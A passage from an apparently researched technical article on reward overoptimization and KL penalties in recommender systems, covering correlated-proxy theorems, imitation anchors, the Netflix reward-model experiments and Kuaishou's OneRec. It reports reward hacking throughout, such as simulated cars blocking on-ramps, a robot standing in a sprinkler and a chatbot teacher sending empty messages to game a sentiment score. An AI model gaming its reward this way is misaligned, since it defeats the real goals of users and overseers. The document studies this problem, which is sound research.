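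*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) used seconds watched as the reward and summed it over whole sessions, with each recommendation counting 5 percent less than the one before. This sum can be up to 20 times the largest single reward. Newer systems often use scores with tighter limits. The reward model in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) predicts the probabilities of a click, a long view, a follow and a gift, which all lie between 0 and 1. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) ranks each viewing time against the same user's past viewing times for videos of similar length.

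| Reward for one recommendation | Highest possible value | Most that changing 0.1% of recommendations can add |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched, replays counted | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Seconds watched, capped at video length | 10,800 for a three-hour video | 10.8 seconds |
| Probability of a click or long view | 1 | 0.001 |
| Percentile rank in the user's own history | 1 | 0.001 |

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy with KL divergence K from the reference policy can change the average score by at most √(K/2). This follows from the inequality behind the σ√(2K) limit. The logarithm in that argument is at most t²/8 for these scores, so the gain is at most K/t + t/8, and minimizing over t gives √(K/2). A policy that moves 0.01 nats can therefore change the average score by at most about 0.07. If the true reward also lies between 0 and 1, the same bound limits how far it can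 fall. The bound is useful only for small moves, since at 2 nats it allows a change of 1, the whole scale.

Bounded scores therefore rule out the unlimited case but not ordinary overoptimization. No score in the three-item catalog was above 3, yet a weak penalty still left users worse off than the reference policy did. Limiting scores can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose designers clip its profits and losses, which removes its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. Similarly, on a bounded scale, a recommendation that someone bitterly regrets may count no worse than one they mildly dislike.

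Recommenders fit the independence assumption poorly. Li and colleagues' collaborative-filtering reward favored items that score well for everyone, so its errors were systematic for users with unusual tastes. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, a study at JD.com, ranked the same candidates by the recommender's own probabilities and by the reward model's scores, then compared how close to the top each ranking put the item the user chose. The reward model helped only in some cases, mainly hard ones where it separated the candidates clearly. Its reliability therefore varies with the user and the candidates, so a single independent error term describes its errors poorly.

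Chidambaram and colleagues make a similar assumption in a theorem about recommenders. They study a policy trained by weighting logged choices by exp(r/λ), where the observed reward r contains independent noise that averages zero and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ratings and clicks satisfy the tail condition because they are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value is below the behavior policy's by no more than

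2σ √(2 log(2|A|/δ)),

where |A| is the number of items in the catalog. The logarithm keeps this from growing quickly, but the number is large to begin with. For a million items, 95 percent confidence and the σ of up to 0.5 that a single click can have, the permitted loss is 5.9, on a scale where nothing can fall by more than 1. The guarantee starts to mean something only if σ is about a sixth as large. The researchers themselves advise choosing λ by validation, because the theoretical limits can be very loose. The noise in their theorem is also noise in observed feedback. A learned reward model makes related mistakes on similar items, so its errors are not independent across the catalog.

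### A proxy that is good until someone optimizes it

A KL penalty can fail even without extreme errors. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for ordinary behavior. They define a correlated proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking again means getting a lower true reward than the reference policy.

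By this definition, the proxy in the three-item catalog is fairly good. Under the reference policy, predicted engagement has a 0.88 correlation with true value, because the bait appears only once in a thousand recommendations. Optimizing the proxy makes the bait common, which removes the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

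Both standard deviations are measured under the reference policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, which for a single recommendation is

χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

If both rewards are scaled to have variance 1 under the reference policy, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance 1 − r². A policy can gain from this part only by shifting probability, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to √((1 − r²)χ²). Any larger proxy gain must include some improvement in the true reward.

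Applied to the three-item catalog, the theorem gives these results:

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Lowest change in true value the theorem allows | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.040 | +0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 5.5 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 323 | −0.97 | −0.92 |

At a β of 1, the theorem guarantees an improvement without anyone measuring the new policy's true value. At 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy doesn't improve. The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to large increases in probability. When the bait becomes 74 times as likely as before, KL weights its new probability by log 74, or 4.3, while chi-squared weights it by 74.

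Using the theorem requires an estimate of r. A platform could ask users how they felt about a sample of ordinary recommendations and compare their answers with predicted engagement. With the right question, this could cover the target gap as well as estimation error. But a survey of 1,000 recommendations from the three-item catalog has a 37 percent chance of missing the bait. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and every gain in predicted engagement would count as real under the formula. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how well the survey covers rare items, which are the ones a policy is likely to exploit.

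A chi-squared penalty also works against new items. Suppose the reference gives a newly uploaded video a probability of one in ten million, and the new policy recommends it 1 percent of the time. That adds about 0.1 nats to the KL divergence but 1,000 to chi-squared. A strict chi-squared penalty would therefore suppress an excellent new video almost as much as a bad one. For an item with zero probability under the reference, the theorem gives no guarantee.

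Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing the situations that policies lead to, not only the actions they take. They use each policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step takes nearly the same actions but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty on the average divergence between actions, whether KL, chi-squared or another of the same family, can in general guarantee an improvement in true reward.

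A feed can drift in the same way. Suppose that seeing one video permanently changes what a person watches. The reference policy shows it in 1 percent of recommendations and the new policy in 2 percent, a divergence of 0.004 nats each time. After 100 recommendations, 87 percent of users have seen it instead of 63 percent. The divergence over the whole sequence is 0.17 nats, so a team that looked at the total would have more warning than one that looked at the average. A recommender could manipulate its users through many small changes of this kind.

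The researchers tested their penalties in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward.

- In a traffic simulator, the true reward was shorter total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move faster.
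- In a pandemic simulator, the policy set lockdown levels, and the proxy left out the political cost.
- In the glucose simulator, the proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the truth.
- In a simple grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered.

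The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
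| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The usual KL penalty prevented disaster in every environment, but it brought little or no improvement over the reference in the pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, nearly all of the further gain came from applying the penalty to occupancy, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The switch mattered more in the grid world. For the chatbot, the difference was within the variation between runs. All these results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

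The later paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* objects that training against one fixed proxy gives no strong guarantee for the wider class of proxies with the same correlation, and proposes optimizing over that whole class instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on actions and on occupancy are identical if a recommender's builders treat each recommendation as a single choice, because in that model the policy doesn't affect which history comes next. On a real platform, recommendations become part of the user's later history, but the one-step model leaves this effect out of both the reward and the penalty.

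A penalty on occupancy would be harder to apply. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this penalty by training a second network to distinguish situations the new policy reaches from those the reference reaches, which requires running both policies. That is easy in a simulator, but a recommender company would need to test the new policy on real users or rely on a simulation of them, because it can't tell from old logs which histories the new policy would create.

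### A copy of a trusted policy

Both theorems so far take the reference policy as given. In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate someone. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to this model also stays close to the person it imitates.

Their Proposition 1 shows that even when the new policy and the trusted policy both have an arbitrarily small divergence from the imitation, the new policy's divergence from the trusted policy can be infinite. Suppose a platform's editors never recommend a certain video, but the model trained on their choices gives it a probability of 0.5 percent. The editors' divergence from the model is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the editors, because it sometimes recommends a video they never recommend.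 Imitation training reduces the editors' divergence from the model but does not control the new policy's divergence from the editors.

Theorem 1 is about novel situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it copies and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Any such hypothesis can be given an extra clause that switches it to maximizing reward if a certain event happens. As long as the event has never happened, both versions predict past data equally well, so the data can't favor either. The altered version has less weight only because its program is longer. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the altered version keeps about a millionth of the original's weight.

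When the event occurs, a reinforcement learner can adopt the altered hypothesis as its policy. Its total divergence from the imitator is then about 14 nats, the equivalent of those 20 bits, however long it continues. According to the theorem, after an unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. That limit depends on how briefly a program can describe the reward, the event and the target level of reward, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this provably helps extraordinarily slowly.

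Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward for each student reply was a sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply was. Mixtral, without the reinforcement learning, was also the anchor. They had trouble finding a fixed penalty that worked, because the teacher either found a good strategy and was no longer restrained by the penalty, or never learned anything. They instead built the policy so that its total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

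With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and shorter exchanges meant that more of them fit in a conversation. The first empty messages used up much of the budget, but once the conversation contained several, the reference policy itself gave further ones a higher probability. With 10 nats, the teacher followed this strategy only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower.

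A KL divergence of ten nats is enough to make an event certain when its original probability was one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy's divergence from real teachers was larger than its divergence from the model that imitates them. The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. It also supports only part of the theory, since silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But the reward for each reply was bounded, so heavy tails did not cause this failure.

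Recommenders fit this theory less well than chatbots do. The theorem requires a trusted demonstrator, but a log usually records the choices of earlier recommenders and of users who sometimes click on things they regret. An SFT model is also far from an ideal imitator. The biggest difference is the horizon, because a policy that chooses one item from a fixed catalog can't take a one-time KL penalty for an unusual start and then collect reward over a long continuation that adds little KL. A model that generates a whole page has somewhat more room to do so, as does one optimized over entire sessions. Wang and colleagues define the reward for a Netflix page as the sum of the rewards for the titles a member saw, so a policy could gain by repeating a pattern that slightly raises the reward for each title.

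Proposition 1 holds without any of these assumptions. It applies to any recommender whose SFT model gives some probability to items that the original policy would never have shown. A model that spreads probability over a whole catalog meets this condition. Recommenders also routinely face unfamiliar situations, because new users and new items arrive every day. The reference policy has the least evidence about these cases, so a small divergence from it is least reassuring there.

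Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. A recommender could ask for help by handing the decision back to an older system or a human editor. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic model.

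### The penalty that recommenders compute

All these theorems assume that the divergence is computed exactly over every possible action. In practice, training estimates it from samples, and *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* shows how much that can matter. Its experiments used GRPO with a β of 0.001, the value that published recommenders with semantic IDs use when they keep a KL penalty. For each user, training sampled 16 items, rewarded the one the user chose next if it was among them, and lowered the probability of the others. It estimated the KL penalty from the same 16 items.

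With this reward, the exact solution could not make the list of the top 500 items, or of any other length, less likely to contain the user's next choice. An item's expected reward is the probability that the user chooses it next, so under the exponential formula the optimal policy can move one item above another only if the user is more likely to choose the item it moves up.

The KL penalty covered only the sampled items, so it did nothing to hold the rest of the ranking in place, and in the actual runs the rest shifted. On a dataset of office products, the share of users whose next item was in the top 10 rose from 16.0 to 16.4 percent, but the share whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8 to 47.7 percent. Training had pushed down plausible items that one user happened not to choose. Because all users share one network, those items also fell in the rankings of similar users who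 would have chosen them. In one run, the relative scores of the top 16 items moved by 1.15 nats from the SFT model, while those of a sample of related items outside the top 16 moved by 1.53 nats.

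## Do recommenders overoptimize a learned reward? The Netflix experiments

In those runs the reward was the user's own next choice, so a faulty reward model could not have caused the loss. Chidambaram and colleagues studied the more worrying case, in which the reward is a model's prediction. They trained a recommender by several methods, two of which pushed it toward high predicted ratings, and tested how well it still found items that users later rated highly. With those two methods, accuracy fell sharply on all three public datasets, usually while predicted ratings rose. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, which is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

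### The recommender and its reward model

The base model was HSTU, a transformer-like architecture designed for long histories of user actions. The researchers trained it separately on each of four datasets to predict users' next choices, and this plain SFT model was the baseline. ML-1M and ML-20M contain film ratings from the MovieLens website. ML-1M has 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and ML-20M has 138,493 users and 26,744 films. The third dataset has ratings of 695,762 books by 811,227 Amazon customers. The fourth comes from Netflix and covers millions of users and thousands of titles.

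The reward model was a shallow extra layer on top of the recommender. It learned to predict how a user would rate the title they had just chosen. Its training data therefore covered only titles that users had chosen, but reinforcement learning later used it to score any title in the catalog.

The researchers compared four ways to train the SFT model further. PPO trained the policy to raise the predicted rating. For DPO, the policy generated two recommendations, and the one that the reward model scored higher was treated as preferred. The other two methods did not need the reward model. They repeated SFT on the logged choices, with one weighting each choice by its observed reward and the other by an exponential function of that reward.

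Before looking at the policies, the researchers compared the reward model's predictions with those made by simple averages. The table shows the mean squared error of each, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Average of all ratings | User's own average | Item's average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | 1.239 | 1.078 | 0.918 | 1.217 |
| ML-20M | 1.094 | 0.955 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Amazon Books | 1.187 | 1.158 | 0.729 | 1.107 |
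| Netflix | 2.568 | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.486 |

On ML-1M, the reward model's error was only 2 percent lower than that of a constant guess, while the error from predicting each item's average rating was 26 percent lower. The reward model did not have the lowest squared error on any dataset. It had the lowest absolute error on Netflix (1.916, against 2.112 for the user's average) and, by a small margin, on ML-20M. On the public datasets, predicting each film's average rating for every user would have worked about as well as the reward model or better.

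The researchers attribute the large errors to sparse user histories. A model with a large average error can still help tell good titles from bad ones. In a Netflix TechBlog post on an earlier version of the work, Chidambaram, Xu and colleagues found that the reward estimates contained enough of this "directional" information to guide training. But the table shows errors only for titles that users had chosen, and errors on the rest of the catalog may be much larger.

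### Predicted ratings rose as accuracy fell

For the main test on the public datasets, the researchers kept only cases where the user rated the next item at least 4.5 out of 5, and checked how high each method had ranked that item. Their main measure, NDCG@10, gives a score of 1 if the item came first, 0.29 if it came tenth and nothing if it came lower. They also took ten recommendations for each of 10,000 user histories and averaged the ratings that the reward model predicted for them. These are the changes relative to plain SFT:

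| Method | ML-1M: accuracy | ML-1M: predicted rating | ML-20M: accuracy | ML-20M: predicted rating | Books: accuracy | Books: predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −93.0% | −12.8% | −88.8% | +17.7% | −97.6% | +13.5% |
| PPO | −76.8% | +15.8% | −33.6% | +0.4% | −71.3% | +4.0% |
| Linear weights | +10.2% | −5.5% | +5.4% | +1.4% | +6.4% | +1.2% |
| Exponential weights | +12.3% | −4.5% | +9.1% | +3.3% | +8.5% | +1.3% |

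The results on Amazon Books fit overoptimization best. DPO raised the average predicted rating from 4.28 to 4.86, close to the maximum of 5, while NDCG@10 fell from 0.0328 to 0.0008. Of the policies compared, it had the highest predicted rating and the lowest accuracy. The two weighted methods raised the predicted rating by little more than 1 percent but ranked users' highly rated next items better than plain SFT did.

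The Netflix results are harder to interpret because the published percentages use the linear-weighted model as the baseline. NDCG@10 was 99.3 percent lower with DPO, 4.9 percent lower with PPO and 106.2 percent higher with exponential weights. DPO clearly failed, but PPO's drop on this measure was not the catastrophic collapse the researchers describe. On the public datasets, linear weights beat plain SFT by 5 to 10 percent. If they did the same on Netflix, PPO would have matched plain SFT or beaten it by up to 5 percent. PPO lost more further down the list, where its top-50 hit rate was 35.7 percent below the linear-weighted model's.

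The very large gain from exponential weights at Netflix is also odd, because they beat linear weights by only 2 to 4 percent on the public datasets. The Netflix test used viewing sequences with high total rewards. In the earlier version of the work, this meant a total above the median for all users, and the test data came from a later date than the training data. Neither the selection of sequences nor the later date explains why the choice of weights mattered so much more at Netflix.

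### Was the reward model to blame?

Chidambaram and colleagues write that PPO and DPO had the highest predicted rewards on all four datasets, but their tables show several exceptions. On ML-20M, PPO had a lower predicted rating than either weighted method. On Netflix, exponential weights raised the predicted reward by 17.3 percent, more than PPO did, while doubling accuracy. A high predicted reward alone is therefore not a sign of reward hacking.

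The most important exception is DPO on ML-1M, where accuracy fell by 93 percent and the predicted rating also fell, to the lowest of any method. A policy exploiting the reward model should have had a high predicted rating. One possible cause is a known fault in DPO's objective, which rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected items even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the resulting fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", and shows that probability can move to much worse answers even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. A recommender that picks one title at a time is similar. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* also describes recommenders trained on preferences whose objective kept improving while their recommendations stopped improving or got worse. It attributes this to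 training that focuses too narrowly on a small set of comparisons, and its remedy adds other signals to help separate relevant from irrelevant items.

The PPO result on ML-20M is puzzling for a different reason. The policy lost a third of its accuracy for a 0.4 percent gain in predicted rating, which is a small gain if it was hacking the reward model. Unstable training could explain this result, as could a reward that trained the policy to ignore personal taste. When Li and colleagues trained a recommender for beauty products only on each item's average score, which is the same for every user, its hit rate in the top ten fell from 0.0851 to 0.0318. The Netflix reward model was often a worse predictor than the item's average, so it may have given PPO little information about personal taste.

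Li and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the reward with random numbers and otherwise trained as before. The hit rate hardly changed, and the number of different items ranked first stayed within 21 of the SFT model's count, so in their setup the training procedure did little damage by itself. Chidambaram and colleagues report no such control for PPO or DPO, where it would have helped.

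The training procedure can make recommendations worse even when the reward is correct. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, removing the negative scores for sampled items that the user had not chosen eliminated both the loss of recall and the gain at the top of the list. Training on those scores alone made the loss at least three times larger. PPO also lowers the probability of items that score below its baseline. But in those experiments GRPO improved the top ten results on most datasets, so this mechanism alone is unlikely to explain PPO's 77 percent fall on ML-1M.

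There is still fairly good evidence of some exploitation of the reward model. In four of the six public comparisons between PPO or DPO and plain SFT, the predicted rating rose by at least 4 percent while accuracy fell by more than 70 percent. In the earlier version of the work, the researchers also tried conservative Q-learning, which lowers value estimates for actions that the data do not cover. It improved recommendations more reliably than PPO or DPO, as one would expect if overestimates of unfamiliar titles were causing much of the trouble.

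The experiment cannot show whether a stronger anchor would have prevented the collapse, because the researchers did not vary the anchor's strength for either method. DPO includes a reference policy by design, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the β that set its strength. The description of PPO mentions clipped updates but no KL penalty, and the appendix gives no coefficient for one.

Li and colleagues did vary the penalty, but raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 changed the number of different items ranked first by at most about 23. For beauty products with semantic IDs, the count rose from 837 to 847, still far below the SFT model's 1,317. A coefficient of 0.01 may still have been too weak, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a tenfold increase is a large one.

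Other Netflix teams had better results with reinforcement learning. *GenRec* reports that GRPO improved on SFT, but the team set it aside because training cost too much. They instead weighted each logged engagement by scores from several reward models. On the Netflix homepage, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raised the predicted page reward and made pages more diverse, the opposite of the narrowing that Li and colleagues saw. But they used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policy, so they call their evaluation "largely circular". They live-tested a different method, which learns the value of each row and title from observed feedback. This method raised Netflix's main engagement metric by 0.24 percent. Members had not yet seen the version trained by reinforcement learning.

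### What a held-out item can and cannot measure

Gao and colleagues could follow true reward because a gold model scored every answer. Chidambaram and colleagues had no ratings for most of the titles their policies recommended, so they tested the policies against titles from the log. This favors policies that resemble the log. If a policy recommends a wonderful film the user never came across, the recommendation counts as a miss.

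The effect can be large. Suppose a user would give top marks to 300 of the 3,706 films in ML-1M. A policy that recommended ten of those 300 at random would make no bad recommendations, but its list would include the film the user watched next only 3.3 percent of the time. Plain SFT had a top-ten hit rate of 24 percent and PPO had one of 6.7 percent, so this policy would score below both.

This means that a fall in accuracy measures both worse recommendations and departure from the log. An anchor reduces that departure almost by definition, so a test on held-out choices will tend to favor anchored policies. None of this is a reason to think that PPO found better films, since its reward model could barely predict ratings.

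Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how well the usual offline tests agree with tests on fuller feedback. They trained conventional recommenders on ordinary logs, then ranked them once on held-out interactions, as is usual, and again on datasets in which people had given feedback on many more items than they would normally encounter. In the film dataset, 51 MovieLens users judged how interested they were in titles recommended by several algorithms. The short-video dataset, KuaiRec, recorded how 1,411 Kuaishou users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos.

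For films, the two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ was 0.21 when recommenders ranked the whole catalog and were scored by NDCG@10. The two tests therefore put about 60 percent of pairs of recommenders in the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For short videos, every version of the usual test correlated negatively with the fuller one, so recommenders that did better on held-out videos tended to do worse on the complete data.

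The recommender that scored best on film users' judgments ranked no higher than 23rd of 97 on any version of the held-out test. It was trained on ratings, while recommenders trained only on which films people had chosen tended to perform more consistently across the user judgments and the held-out test. The comparison in the Netflix study is worryingly similar, because some of its methods optimize for high ratings while its test checks whether the log records a choice.

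The parallel has limits. Parajuli and colleagues tested no generative recommenders, and their film sample was small. The KuaiRec data lacked a usable time order, which may have contributed to the reversal. They also mostly compared working recommenders, whereas DPO lost 89 to 98 percent of its accuracy on the public datasets. A loss that large, under a reward model this weak, probably reflects real failure. The smaller differences call for more caution, including the 9 to 12 percent gains from exponential weights, because those weights emphasize the same kind of highly rated logged choices that make up the test.

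### Putting the anchor into the weights

Exponential reward-weighted SFT, the method that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend, is a form of anchoring. As derived earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the behavior policy's probability for each item by exp(r/λ) and rescales. One can train a model to imitate that policy without running it.

Call the ideal policy π\*, the behavior policy π_b and the model being trained π. The KL divergence of π\* from π is a constant minus the average of log π(a) under π\*, so the training loss is

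−Σ π\*(a) log π(a) = −(1/Z) Σ π_b(a) exp(r(a)/λ) log π(a).

The right side is an average over items drawn from π_b, and the log is a collection of such items. The model can therefore minimize

−(1/N) Σ exp(rᵢ/λ) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum runs over N logged choices, and sᵢ is the user's history before choice aᵢ. Nobody has to estimate the behavior policy's probabilities, because the items it favored already appear more often in the log. Nobody has to predict a reward either, because every item in the sum has an observed one.

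This loss leaves out Z, which varies by history. That wouldn't affect a perfectly flexible model, because Z is the same for every item a given user might choose. But a real model has to share its capacity among users, so leaving out Z gives more influence to users who rate generously. With raw star ratings and a λ of 0.5, a user who gives their favorite films five stars counts about 55 (e⁴) times as much as a user who loves their favorites equally but gives them three.

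*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) studies linear weights in a loop in which the current policy collects new data and a new policy imitates those data in proportion to their rewards. The Netflix study, by contrast, had a fixed log and could not collect fresh feedback after each round. In that setting, linear weights on raw ratings give a five-star choice only five times the influence of a one-star choice. Exponential weights give it 55 times the influence at a λ of 1 and nearly 3,000 times at 0.5.

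Exponential weighting also treats noise differently from linear weighting. Suppose similar users always give one film four stars and split evenly between three and five stars for another. The average ratings are equal, and so are the average linear weights. But at a λ of 0.5, the divisive film gets 3.8 times the average exponential weight, because a five-star rating adds far more than a three-star rating takes away. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes the same preference in general terms, stating that an exponential objective with a positive parameter is risk-seeking and emphasizes the best outcomes. This may be desirable for a film recommender if the model can learn who gives the fives, but if the split is random, the weighting favors noise.

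### The λ sweep

Chidambaram and colleagues then varied λ on the three public datasets, which directly tests how closely a recommender should follow its logged data. As λ increased, all five accuracy measures rose and then fell, peaking at around 0.5 to 1. The pattern was the same at the best and the last training epoch, so the choice of when to stop training does not explain it.

The decline at large λ follows from the formula, because the weights become nearly equal and the method reduces to plain SFT. The researchers attribute the decline at small λ to noise in the ratings, which the exponential amplifies. This second decline is a kind of overoptimization even though there is no reward model to exploit, which complicates their description of the method as "immune to reward hacking".

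However, a small λ also wastes data. With raw ratings and a λ of 0.25, a four-star choice has less than 2 percent of the weight of a five-star choice, so the model learns almost entirely from five-star choices. It may do worse because it has fewer useful examples. Adding artificial noise to the ratings would help distinguish the two explanations, because the best λ should increase with the added noise if noise is responsible.

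The sweep is still the clearest evidence in the study that the strength of an anchor matters for recommenders. But it tested weighted SFT, which only reweights logged choices. PPO searches the whole catalog for high predicted rewards, so a λ that works well for weighted SFT is a poor guide to the KL penalty PPO would need.

### How much noise do the guarantees cover?

Chidambaram and colleagues' guarantee for noisy rewards, too loose to be useful for clicks, does not help with star ratings either. For ML-20M, take 26,744 items, 95 percent confidence and noise with a standard deviation of one star. This is a plausible size, since predictions from a film's average rating typically miss by about that much. The permitted loss relative to the behavior policy is then

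2√(2 log(2 × 26,744 / 0.05)) ≈ 10.5 stars.

On a scale that stops at five, this rules out nothing.

A second theorem shows how λ enters. Let ε be half of that figure, about 5.3 stars. With 95 percent confidence, the noise on every item is smaller than ε, so it changes each item's weight by a factor of at most exp(ε/λ). Rescaling the probabilities can add another factor of the same size. Each probability is therefore within a factor of exp(2ε/λ) of what it would be without noise. Since the noise-free policy is at least as good as the behavior policy, the loss from noise is at most

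R (exp(2ε/λ) − 1),

where R is the highest possible reward.

At a λ of 1, near the best value in the sweep, the bound allows a loss of about 190,000 stars. To guarantee a loss of no more than half a star, λ would have to be at least 111. A five-star choice would then count only 4 percent more than a one-star choice, and the result would be hard to distinguish from plain SFT. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst combination of errors across the entire catalog. It correctly suggests that noisier rewards call for a larger λ, but the evidence for using a λ near 1 comes from the experiments.

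Both theorems also leave out the target gap, because they assume that noise averages to zero and define the "true reward" as the feedback users would give on average. If someone stops watching a favorite show because it is bedtime, that noise might average out over many viewings, but widespread regret after finishing a series would not.

Some estimation errors are also systematic. People click more on whatever appears at the top of a page, so a title's clicks partly reflect where an earlier system put it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) shows that standard corrections for the logging policy remain biased when a title's position affects which rewards go unobserved. Exponential weighting doesn't use a learned reward model, so it avoids the errors such a model makes on unfamiliar titles, but it keeps any bias already in the log.

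Suppose a series that viewers regret watching makes up 10 percent of logged choices, and its average feedback is one star too high. Every other title has accurate feedback, and the series deserves the same rating as the rest. Even with unlimited, noiseless data, exponential weighting raises its share to 23 percent at a λ of 1 and 45 percent at 0.5. A larger λ reduces the increase, but no value of λ brings the share below the 10 percent in the log.

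## What did Kuaishou's deployed recommender show?

Kuaishou could show its recommender's choices to millions of people and measure how they responded, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues had to judge new recommendations against an old log. Kuaishou's tests of OneRec are therefore closer to the language-model experiments in which a gold model scored every answer. In several tests, predicted engagement rose much faster than real engagement, and in one of them real watch time fell. No decline was as severe as the collapse in the Netflix study.

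### Pairs chosen by a reward model

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described the first version in February 2025. A model with 1 billion parameters generated a session, the batch of five to ten short videos that the app returns for one request. It first learned to imitate successful sessions, such as those in which the user watched at least five of the videos. A separate reward model predicted a session's watch time and the chances of a view, a follow and a like.

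For 1 percent of the training examples, the current model generated 128 candidate sessions, and DPO trained it to prefer the one the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The imitation loss applied to every example. DPO's reference policy was the model from the previous round, so it changed each round, and only the imitation loss kept pulling the model toward logged sessions.

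In offline tests, the average predicted watch-time score rose by 3 percent and the highest by 26 percent. The highest predicted chance of a like rose by 82 percent. But the same reward model was used to score these sessions and to select the training pairs, so a recommender that exploited flaws in the reward model would also have appeared to improve.

The live test used 1 percent of the main page's traffic. Compared with Kuaishou's existing system, total watch time was 1.21 percent higher without the DPO stage and 1.68 percent higher with it, so optimizing the learned reward seems to have produced a real gain of about half a percentage point. The online results for likes were weaker, and Deng and colleagues list them as a limitation. They don't report likes with and without DPO, so readers can't tell how much of the predicted 82 percent was real.

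### One score for many kinds of feedback

By June 2025, when the *OneRec Technical Report* appeared, Kuaishou had replaced DPO with a variant of GRPO and built a new reward, the P-Score. A neural network with a branch for each kind of feedback, such as clicks, long views and likes, feeds a final branch that outputs one number between 0 and 1. Training compares this number with all the labels at once. For one user and one video, let qₖ be the true probability of feedback k, wₖ the weight on that feedback and p the score. The expected loss is

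−Σ wₖ [ qₖ log p + (1 − qₖ) log(1 − p) ],

which is smallest at

p = Σ wₖqₖ / Σ wₖ.

If the weights are the same for everyone, a perfectly trained P-Score is a weighted average of the feedback probabilities. With equal weights on long views and likes, a video with a 40 percent chance of a long view and a 2 percent chance of a like scores 0.21. Kuaishou's engineers wanted to replace hand-tuned sums of this kind with a personalized score. The predictions in the P-Score are specific to each user, but the engineers still adjust the weights that balance long views against likes.

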